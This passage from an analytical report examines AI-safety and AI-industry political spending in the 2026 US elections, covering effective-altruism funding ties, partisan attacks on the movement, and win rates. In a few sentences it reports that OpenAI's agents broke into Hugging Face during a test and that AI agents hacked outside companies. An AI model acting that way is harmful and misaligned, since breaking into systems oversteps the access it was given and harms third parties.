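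"Loosely tied" could mean any of the four kinds of tie. The statement about Moskovitz is more precise, but it covers only Public First at the time of its launch. His philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, has supported Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), so the movement's largest funder has helped Carson's policy work even if it gave nothing to his election network. Outsiders cannot check the denial about Moskovitz, because Public First Action does not name its donors.

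The super PACs do name their donors. In April 2026, Transformer wrote that the six individuals who had given by then included Jan Leike, Peter Lofgren and others "linked to the effective altruism and Bay Area AI safety community." That phrase combines two overlapping groups without specifying which donors belong to which. The ties reported so far for Leike and Michael Cohen are mostly a job in AI safety and support for regulating AI.

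Dario Amodei's ties are better documented. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article in Khaleej Times, calls him a key figure in the movement's early days. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who works at the company. Dario Amodei says he is not a member of the movement. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes Daniela telling Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Dario may never have accepted the name, but he spent years among people who did. His $1 million gift to Public First PAC is one of the largest from any individual.

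Even if every named donor were an effective altruist, they would account for only about 15 percent of what the three super PACs had raised by the end of September. The nonprofit supplied 82 percent, and nobody outside it knows whose money that was. The network therefore has not shown that it is free of the movement's donors, nor have its critics shown that those donors provide most of the money.

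### Leaders and staff

The network looks more independent of effective altruism when judged by its leaders. Chris Stewart came from Congress and a think tank close to Trump, and nothing in his published career history connects him with the movement. Carson has spoken to an AI safety organization and knows its arguments, but this shows shared interests at most. The clearest personal tie is indirect, through ARI, whose co-founder Eric Gastfriend was openly an effective altruist in 2024.

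News reports on the network mostly quote its founders and spokesman, so less is known about everyone else. Once the nonprofit's tax return is public, a reader could look up the previous jobs of the people it lists. Finding one or two former employees of effective-altruist organizations would not mean much, since many people in AI policy have worked for one. It would matter more if such people held most of the positions responsible for choosing races and approving spending.

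Some conservatives would not count Stewart's presence as evidence that the groups had escaped the label. The Washington Examiner reported in May 2026 that the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, had counted about six lobbyists and firms with Republican connections working for the movement and argued that the movement hired them as "cover." In the group's view, the staff, donors and policies behind these Republicans were still overwhelmingly Democratic.

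The test of this theory is what the Republicans are allowed to do with the money. Defending Our Values PAC spent $7.88 million, nearly all of it to help Republicans, including some who wanted Trump's framework to replace state AI laws. That would be a lot of money to spend only to look bipartisan. But nobody has published an account of who chose how to spend it, and the unnamed donors could have made the final decisions.

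Humans First, the conservative group that began as a project of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), had a harder time with the same suspicion. CAIS received early funding from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, argued that the group was a regulatory program repackaged for conservatives. Amy Kremer, its chair, replied that she did not know who Moskovitz was, that he had not given to CAIS for several years, and that Humans First had become separate before she joined. She did not address the startup loan from CAIS, which is a more direct tie than any that critics have documented for Public First.

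Irreplaceable, a newer group launched in August 2026, recruits students for protests against AI and pays its organizers $2,000 a week. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* calls it "effective altruism-linked" because its strategist, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for CAIS. Ornstein had helped organize Humans First during the month it was bipartisan. Irreplaceable does not disclose its donors, so the label rests on one shared employee and a statement that the group originated at CAIS. There is no comparable account on record of Public First's origins.

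### What reporters call the network

Gizmodo's coverage of the launch explained effective altruism to readers and named Sam Bankman-Fried as one of its most prominent members, but said the movement was "not on the map politically."

After Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026, reporters could describe the network more briefly. Bloomberg Government, the *New York Times* and NPR all described the network or its super PACs as backed by the company. A large AI company is more familiar to readers, or at least easier to understand, than effective altruism, which takes a paragraph to explain. Transformer, whose readers follow AI policy, continued to mention the movement.

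"Anthropic-backed" therefore seems to have replaced the effective-altruism label in most general news coverage of the network. But this impression comes from prominent articles and could be wrong about local newspapers and conservative sites. A proper count would start by searching a news database for every article from November 2025 to December 2026 that names any of the network's four bodies. Copies of a wire story should count once, or be weighted by readership, because one Reuters article can appear on dozens of sites.

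The next step would be to record how each article first describes the network. Two people should code the articles independently and compare results. They would have to separate a reporter's own description from an opponent's quotation, since only the reporter's description shows what the press has accepted. They would also need a rule for phrases such as "loosely tied," which is weaker than "funded by." A random sample would give a rough answer. If 20 of 200 sampled articles mentioned effective altruism, the share among all articles would probably be between 7 and 15 percent.

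The dates of the mentions matter as much as their total number. If Anthropic's gift changed the coverage, "Anthropic-backed" should become common after February 12. Mentions of effective altruism might then rise again in September, when the Trump administration began attacking the movement by name.

### How opponents used the label

David Sacks made a similar charge in early November 2025, shortly before Carson and Stewart announced Public First, when he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt estimates that a few donors close to effective altruism have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the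 largest donor.

Effective-altruist donors do fund many organizations, and the movement should expect questions about that. Sacks went further and claimed that the money had changed public opinion, noting that 83 percent of people in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticize an official priority. Comparing the United States with other rich democracies where these donors spend little would be more useful.

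Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If propaganda had caused the public's worry, people should have picked up the donors' fears first. By the fall of 2026 large numbers of Americans did fear extinction, which fits Sacks's theory better, but by then AI agents had hacked outside companies and the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for a slowdown.

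Other conservative writers covered the subject at about the same time. The Washington Examiner's coverage page, *Effective Altruism*, lists two investigations from that month, one about fellows in government offices and one about a media fellowship. Erwin's *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* compared the movement to hippies who wanted to destroy America's nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

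Leading the Future was more cautious. Its founders had complained of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI. The published excerpts of its December 2025 ad against Bores mention Sam Bankman-Fried but not effective altruism. That was probably sensible, since far more voters would recognize his fraud case than the movement.

In May 2026, the New York Post accused the effective-altruism movement of placing more than 80 journalists in major newsrooms, according to *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), a post on the blog Awesome Capital that reproduced part of the story. But the label stayed fairly obscure until September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about AI.

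According to DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, influential X users on the right wondered whether Coxon's post was part of a campaign. Some began tracing the funding of AI safety nonprofits and kept finding the term "Effective Altruism." Within a week, the administration was using the term too. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology "pretty dystopian" on Fox News. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that officials were deliberately casting effective altruists as the enemy.

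The attacks spread quickly. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) describes a New York Post story that linked Amodei and other advocates of a slowdown to effective altruism. The Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel." *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

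The best-known document from those weeks is the so-called White House memo, excerpts of which Axios published on September 24. It circulated inside the White House, but was written by a Trump political adviser who does not work there. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families." The adviser also listed Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network and called his family and professional connections "The Anthropic knot." Other passages brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but did not directly tie Amodei to any of them.

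None of these attacks mainly targeted Public First. The administration wanted to discredit Amodei and the people calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic is the only publicly known donor to Public First Action, so calling the company a front for effective altruism also implicates the network. Malone and Malone, a couple who write a newsletter critical of government health policy, made that connection in September. They described Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action as part of a system in which one movement funds both the researchers who define a danger and the policy groups that propose the remedy.

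Their version is stronger than Sacks's because, as they write, "None of this requires a conspiracy." People can sincerely agree and still owe their jobs to the same few donors, and outsiders may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. This is a good reason not to count endorsements from five groups with one funder as five separate opinions. It does not show that the groups are wrong, and it hardly applies to Republicans such as Celeste Maloy, who opposed preemption for their own reasons.

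### The Stanford Review's investigation

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claimed in the fall of 2026 that effective altruists had planned the public push for a slowdown. Its account begins in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A week after the break-in was disclosed, 1,300 AI lab employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. The letter was followed by an independent report on the break-in, by Coxon's resignation and by Amodei's essay.

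| Claim | Evidence in the article | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The people involved are effective altruists | Accounts on the movement's online forum, past jobs, marriages and former roommates | Strong for a few, such as Beth Barnes, who founded a student effective-altruism society in 2015. A forum account alone shows little |
| The organizations belong to one network | Shared donors, including Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn's fund | Many of them do share funders |
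| Members of Congress acted with the network | Donations "from Anthropic" to Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | A federal contractor cannot give to candidates, so the money must have come from employees or their PAC |
| Coxon's resignation was a planned media event | The *Wall Street Journal* published its interview 18 minutes before his post | Coxon arranged publicity in advance. It does not show who else planned it |
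| Anthropic is the main funder of Public First | None beyond the statement | Anthropic is the largest known donor |

The article mentions Public First when discussing Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's leaders, who gave to Jobs and Democracy PAC on April 22. The Review correctly reports that most of this committee's money comes from the nonprofit. It also says the nonprofit "itself is primarily funded by Anthropic."

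That last claim is doubtful. The network said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, and Anthropic's second gift came in July. If the network's figure is right, the company has provided at most 40 percent of the total. The Review also doesn't mention that none of the company's money was supposed to reach the committee Adler gave to, although the gifts may have freed other donations for it. The claim would have been better supported if it had been about Anthropic's employees, whose donations did help fund that committee through Public First PAC.

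The larger problem is the claim that these events were planned. A dramatic accident led to bills, an open letter, an investigation and a resignation, which is roughly what one would expect if many people already worried about such accidents and knew each other. To show that someone directed the events, the Review would need messages, a shared schedule or payments for particular actions. The CEOs of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic, also endorsed Amodei's essay within hours.

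Obernolte fits the Review's account of an effective-altruist campaign especially poorly. The Review includes his FRONTIER Act in the campaign, but the bill would block the kind of state laws that Public First wants to protect, so a network that controlled both the bill and Public First would be working against itself.

The article does establish that AI safety is a small field in which many people share funders, employers and sometimes homes. A few weeks later, The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* made a similar argument about paid organizers who recruit students. Neither article shows that the movement chose Public First's candidates or wrote its ads.

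### How the groups and the movement replied

Public First's published answers about its funding have avoided the subject of effective altruism. The network has therefore not repeated the label its opponents favor, but its Republican allies have no official answer to use when asked about the movement.

Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, said it was "not a theme of the organization." *Misanthropic Altruism*, a critical essay in Compact, says many others had already dropped the name because of Bankman-Fried. It also reports that six philanthropies aligned with the movement made $1.25 billion in grants in 2025. Dropping the name can backfire, because when an opponent later finds an old job or a forum account, an ordinary fact looks like something the person was hiding.

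The movement's own organizations took the opposite approach. In November 2026, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now." He admitted that its ideas were strange enough to be misinterpreted and said the movement should explain them better. He also said that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. If so, large totals can overstate spending on AI. The Bull Moose Project's figure of $5.9 billion over six years includes many kinds of grants, so it is a poor measure of how much went into AI politics.

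Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the founders of effective altruism, at first thought the Defense Department's slogan was satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he defends the movement mainly with its charitable record. He cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $2.6 billion in donations to the organizations it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to people who call effective altruism a cult, but voters can't learn from it who is paying for ads about AI.

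An Economist editorial, republished in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, argued that critics of AI "doomerism" find it easier to attack the people than their argument. It also called the movement dangerous in some respects because its adherents can reason their way to odd conclusions. Criticism from the left was harsher. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* treated the philosophy as a convenient excuse for billionaires to accumulate power. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* found many of the ideas absurd but rejected the conclusion that AI was therefore safe. Democrats and Republicans who want AI regulation can easily take that position.

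### Whether voters and politicians act on it

Before the attacks, very few Americans knew what effective altruism was. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Twelve percent said they had heard of it, but Rethink Priorities estimated that only 1 or 2 percent really had.

The gap is so large because people often claim to recognize a term when they only understand the words in it. When surveyed, 8 percent of respondents said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy," a movement the researchers had invented. A YouGov survey of 1,000 people put familiarity with effective altruism at 22 percent. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* explains why that was almost certainly too high. In an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19 percent claimed to know the term, but only 2.6 percent still counted as familiar with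 it after the strictest checks.

If 2 percent of voters knew what the label meant, a House primary with 88,000 voters would include fewer than 1,800 of them. The share was probably higher in Bores's district, where many voters are highly educated. Even so, a candidate attacking Public First in the spring of 2026 had little reason to use the term. Phil Lyman in Utah, Nida Allam in North Carolina and Micah Lasher in New York all attacked AI money instead. Among the ads that reporters described in detail, only Think Big's line about Bankman-Fried came close to the older charge. Searching Google's archive of political ads for the phrase "effective altruism" would show whether other groups tried it.

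More people must have heard the term since September, when cabinet officials were using it and Coxon's post had more than 170 million views. Measuring the increase would require a new survey with the same checks. The Politico poll suggests that the attacks did not calm fears about AI, and Forlini writes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown. But the attacks came at the same time as Coxon's warning and the statements from AI executives, so a single poll cannot separate their effects.

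A survey experiment could measure the label's effect on votes directly. Researchers would describe the same candidate, with the same positions on AI, to everyone. They would tell one group that supporters of AI safeguards had helped her, another that effective altruists had paid for the help, and a third that Anthropic had. Comparing the groups' answers among Republicans and among Democrats would show which description reduces her support most. The poll by Guardrails Action and Data for Progress tested only company money. Common Dreams reported that about three in five Republicans in the poll's three states said they would be less likely to support a candidate helped by super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives.

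Politicians who favor AI rules have also reacted more visibly to AI companies than to effective altruism. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and wants strict regulation, urged all Democrats to refuse campaign money from AI industry billionaires, which, taken literally, includes Amodei. In the press accounts of Public First's races, no candidate turns down its help because of effective altruism.

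The label did more damage at Humans First, where criticism of the group's origins probably helped end its attempt to include both parties. Even so, Trump supporters signed Kremer's letter in May, when stories about those origins were already out. They could vouch for her loyalty to Trump, whatever they thought of the people who helped start the group.

Most of these choices came before the administration adopted the label in September. When Republican members of Congress accepted Public First's ads in the spring, no one at the Pentagon was calling its cause un-American. Their support will be harder to keep if Congress votes on a broad AI safety bill while the White House calls the bill the work of effective altruists.

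## Judging what the spending achieved

In the November 2026 elections, Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when that count appeared, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi.

Public First's win rate was 59 percent, and Leading the Future's was between 85 and 90 percent. The press nevertheless treated the election as a bad result for Leading the Future. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn spending into victories. Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Carson had an obvious reason to say so, but the win rates do little to refute his claim.

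### Why the win rates are hard to compare

Leading the Future won so often largely because it chose safe seats. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in districts its candidates were expected to win, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Supporting a popular incumbent adds a win to the group's record without changing who sits in Congress, though it may earn the incumbent's gratitude.

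Primary losses also count differently from group to group. Alex Bores never reached the November ballot, but he lowers Public First's win rate as much as a candidate who lost in November. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, the only one of its first 28 candidates to lose a primary by July.

Neither rate includes campaigns against a candidate. Defeating Bores was Leading the Future's most expensive project, but the group's 41 winners don't reflect it. Public First's 10 winners likewise leave out its campaign against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. Citation Needed's *Elections* counts any race in which a group got the result it wanted as a success, including the defeat of a candidate it opposed. Under that rule, the Bores primary is a win for Leading the Future and a loss for Public First.

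The totals also differ. Citation Needed counted 50 races for Leading the Future, while NDTV Profit reported 48 candidates. For Public First, Citation Needed had counted only 14 races by late October. Its tracker relies on federal filings by the network's own committees, which leave out help that went through other groups.

The biggest problem with a win rate is that it gives every race the same weight. Public First's $262,625 for Pete Ricketts counts as much as its $15 million for Bores. White's *Election results* found that super PAC money from the crypto and AI industries combined achieved its goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. But only 72 percent of the $133.8 million went to the winning side, because the groups lost some of their most expensive races.

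The same calculation makes Public First's record look worse. At least 60 percent of the $26.4 million that its two party committees spent on ads supported candidates who lost, and nearly all of that losing share was for Bores. Including the money it sent through other groups to help Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener lowers the share to about half. Leading the Future spent at least a fifth of its $37.3 million on candidates who lost. These shares are minimums because they include only the defeats identified in the main press reports.

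### The contested races

A race that either party could have won is a better test of what spending achieved than a safe seat. White classifies a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates elections, rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party. The ratings on her site are fixed as of late October. The date matters in places like South Carolina, which looked solidly Republican when Leading the Future first announced help there.

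The table is slightly broader, listing general elections that reporters described as close or risky and whose results appeared in the main reports on AI money.

| Race | Candidate | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future: $5.2 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future: $590,428 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future: more than $500,000 | Lost |
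| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future: more than $300,000, in the primaries | Won |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First: $857,426, plus $740,265 against a primary rival | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First: $2 million through Latino Victory Fund, plus $599,445 against Evans | Won |
| Pennsylvania | Bob Brooks (D) | Public First: $263,250 | Won |

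In the close races in the table, Leading the Future's candidates won one of four and Public First's won two of three. Every Democrat won and every Republican lost, so Leading the Future did worse because more of its candidates in these races were Republicans. The difference is not evidence that Public First spent its money better.

Public First had an especially poor result in Florida's 25th district. It spent nearly $1.6 million there, more than on any other Republican contest, to get Singer nominated over Daniel Franzese. The network's committee was right that Singer could win the primary, but Singer then lost the general election to Moskowitz, a Democratic incumbent whom Leading the Future had spent about a fifth of that sum to help.

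Public First's most valuable wins were probably those of Rutinel and Wiener, because both had already written and passed state AI laws. The network's help may have mattered most to Valerie Foushee, who won her North Carolina primary by about 1,200 votes. Axios judged that the network's $1.6 million "likely helped" her (*OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, who won her Utah primary easily, probably did not need the help.

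Public First spent roughly $16 million on races other than Bores's, including the money for Wiener and Rutinel that went through other groups. If each $1 million raised a candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points, a rate chosen only for illustration, that spending would have gained the network less than one additional seat. Even at three times that rate, it would account for only two or three of the 10 victories.

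Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC with labor money, had better results from a smaller budget. It opposed Flint in Montana and Representative Jimmy Gomez in California, and both lost. Two summaries of the same TechCrunch article differ on the cost. Daily Caller News Foundation reports more than $1 million against each man, while UA.News seems to give slightly more than $1 million for both together. The group also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez.

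Flint's defeat fits the national swing toward Democrats. Gomez's is one of the few November results involving AI money that the swing cannot explain, because he is a Democrat who lost in an excellent year for his party. Voters may have had other reasons to replace him, and without polling from the district nobody can tell how much the ads contributed.

### What Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham

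Published figures for Graham's race range from $2 million to $5.2 million. They differ mainly because some cover one committee and others cover two.

| Published sum | Reported by | Date | Committees included |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $2 million | Daily Caller News Foundation, relaying WIRED | Just after the election | American Mission |
| More than $4.1 million | NDTV Profit | Just after the election | The network as a whole, with no committee named |
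| $4.8 million | Stan and UA.News | November 5 for Stan | American Mission and Building the Future |
| $5.2 million | Citation Needed | November 22 | American Mission and Building the Future |

American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, was the first to help her. On September 16, Leading the Future announced $2 million in ads for Republican Senate candidates in four states, including South Carolina. Building the Future, the committee that supports data centers, joined in mid-October as the race tightened.

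Miller and colleagues cannot be right to credit Building the Future with the whole $4.8 million, because the committee had spent only $2.5 million on all its races by November 22, according to Citation Needed. At least $2.7 million of the $5.2 million must therefore have come from American Mission. The latest total is probably the most complete, since trackers had more time to add notices filed in the last days. Nobody has explained the $4.1 million, which may come from an earlier count.

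President Trump had picked Graham for the race, in a state he won by 18 points in 2024, but she received 46.5 percent of the vote. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for stronger protections for children online. Carson told Miller and colleagues that the result showed "being pro-data center can't help you." That may be true, but Republicans did far worse than usual in many places, including South Carolina. A simple check is to compare Graham's official returns with those of the state's other Republican candidates. If she ran well behind them, something about her or her campaign hurt her, but if she ran about level with them, the data center nickname probably made little difference.

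### Separating the money from everything else

Republicans had good reasons to expect a bad year regardless of ads about AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Other big spenders fared no better than Leading the Future. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main Republican super PAC for Senate races, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its top races. Elon Musk gave more than $445 million, and the Senate candidate he spent the most to help, Ken Paxton of Texas, lost.

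Anger over data centers mattered in some places. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Miller and colleagues say unease about data centers helped Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race in Texas. But Public First can take little credit for this, because its Republican committee has no position on data centers and its main demands concern transparency, chip exports and state authority.

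NDTV Profit reported that a series of hacks using AI also worried the public during the year. The most alarming reports began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Foushee, Maloy and Rutinel had already won their primaries by then, so fear of that incident cannot explain their nominations. Candidates in a primary also belong to the same party, which removes most of the effect of a national swing. The spring and summer primaries are therefore better evidence of what the networks' money achieved than the November results.

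AI appeared to be a decisive issue in exit polls. In one cited by Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major factor" in their decision. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. These numbers are surprisingly high, given that the pollster David Shor had ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues in September.

Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Shor compared AI with many other subjects, while a voter asked about AI alone can call it a major factor and say the same about prices, immigration and the war. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centers, so someone who objects to a noisy data center near her house might answer yes without having any opinion about safety tests for advanced models.

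Even if the voters who gave that answer strongly favored Democrats, that would not show that either network changed their votes. Some would have voted for Democrats anyway and then named AI as one of their reasons. Voters can also care about AI because of news reports, a layoff or a neighbor's campaign against a data center, without having seen an ad from Public First. Many who did see one would have learned little about AI from it, because most of the networks' ads for candidates were about other subjects.

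A researcher could better judge the spending's effect by matching each district where a network spent heavily with similar districts where it spent nothing, using past election results and the national swing. If candidates with the network's help consistently did better than those in the matched districts, the money would be a plausible reason. The estimate would be rough because there are so few contested races, and it would be biased upward because the networks tend to choose likely winners.

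### Did legislators stop fearing Leading the Future?

Carson had promised that officials who supported AI safeguards would not stand alone. The network could therefore have succeeded without winning many races if its existence made legislators less afraid of an industry campaign against them. Sacha Haworth, who runs Tech Oversight, told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out." If Public First reduced that fear, the effect should be visible in what politicians said, which bills they sponsored and how they voted.

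After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced." Doug Fiefia won his Republican primary in Utah after defying the White House. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against a freeze on state AI laws. Bores told Pluribus News, in an article carried by Arizona Capitol Times, that his race had moved AI from "a minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics.

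The letter is good evidence that some people were not afraid of Leading the Future, but weaker evidence that Public First was the reason. Most of the signers are state legislators, who had less to fear from Leading the Future because it spent mainly on races for Congress. In the main press accounts of the campaign, no member of Congress credits Public First's money for a bill or a vote.

Leading the Future's own choices may be more revealing. Bores, Rutinel and Wiener, who all wrote prominent state AI laws, ran for Congress in 2026. According to Citation Needed's figures, essentially all of the money the network spent against candidates went toward opposing Bores. It made no comparable effort against Rutinel or Wiener. It may have held back because Public First's spending for Bores had made such attacks look expensive, or because the attacks had given Bores publicity and support that he would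 not otherwise have had. House Democrats' main super PAC had also discouraged AI groups from entering Rutinel's primary. Public First deserves some of the credit if the first explanation is right, and perhaps if the second is, but nobody at Leading the Future has said publicly which one is correct.

Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, is the best-known politician to disappoint the industry group Leading the Future. He publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose, after it had spent more than $2 million on ads for him, according to NDTV Profit.

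Donalds's decision suggests that a politician can take the industry's help and still vote against its wishes. But it does not show how much Public First, which had also run ads for him, influenced him. Governor Ron DeSantis had already proposed an AI "bill of rights" in Florida, so Donalds was joining a position popular among Republicans in his state. A governor also has an interest in state power that a member of Congress may not share.

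Other politicians whom Leading the Future helped have been more ambiguous. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million in support, wants "federal guardrails" to make sure AI develops "carefully and transparently." That wording fits the positions of both Public First and Leading the Future, which says it wants national rules. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, said that he had concerns about AI but emphasized "preserving American innovation and competitiveness," which is close to the network's own language. Both men made these statements after the election, and neither had yet had to choose between specific bills.

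Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, offered a simpler explanation for any decline in fear of the industry's spending. In a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, he said that members would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of that spending. If he is right, public opinion protected supporters of AI rules better than Public First did. The two explanations overlap, since Daniel Eth had argued that a second group of donors would make it easier for politicians to side with voters. But public opinion changed so much during 2026 that the donors may have added little.

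Some people who follow political money disagree that the industry failed. In Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center said that the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off once the new Congress took office. He said this before the election, when a Republican majority was still possible. His prediction could still prove correct, because the network helped 41 members of the new Congress and some of them will probably be willing to talk to it.

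The threat of future attacks on House members has weakened but not disappeared. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Two of Leading the Future's best-known donors had already pulled back by then. But the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028.

### What Congress can do now

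Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, answered Public First's claims of victory by pointing out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. He said that "any group, staff member, or failed candidate" serious about regulation should build a broad coalition. The "failed candidate" was presumably Bores. Hunt is right about the votes. Even if every candidate Public First helped turns out to be a loyal ally, the Democrats' 56 senators will still be four votes short.

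The same 60-vote rule is a bigger obstacle to Leading the Future's plan for a federal law that overrides state AI rules. Even if every Republican supported the law, 16 Democrats would have to join them, and Democratic leaders would have to allow a vote. If neither side can find 60 votes, the states keep their authority, which is one of Public First's main goals. But there would also be no federal safety law, and AI companies would face tighter rules only in states that had passed them.

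Leading the Future may be satisfied with a stalemate over federal safety rules. Matt Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the industry's aim in safe seats might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress." A few members on the relevant committee can weaken or delay a bill without persuading a majority. If that was the aim, the money spent on safe incumbents was less wasteful than it looks in a table of contested races.

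The members elected in November take office in January 2027, so the new Congress has not voted on anything. Representative Lori Trahan's outline, which would let states go further than federal rules, and the bipartisan push for stricter chip limits in the defense bill both came from the outgoing Congress. Public First wants both changes, but there is little evidence that it prompted either. Trahan does not appear among the candidates in its super PACs' filings, and the push for chip limits followed a spying scandal.

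Democrats can investigate AI companies without Republican votes, because the party that controls a chamber also controls its committees. Some of those investigations could cover Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that companies would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing." Representative Greg Casar wants the House majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

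Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots and to demand "federal transparency, accountability, and technical standards" for generative AI. As co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, she can now work on a bill with a majority behind her. A vote on Trahan's outline would also force McAdams and Panetta to explain what they mean by federal rules, because they would have to decide whether Utah and California may pass stronger ones.
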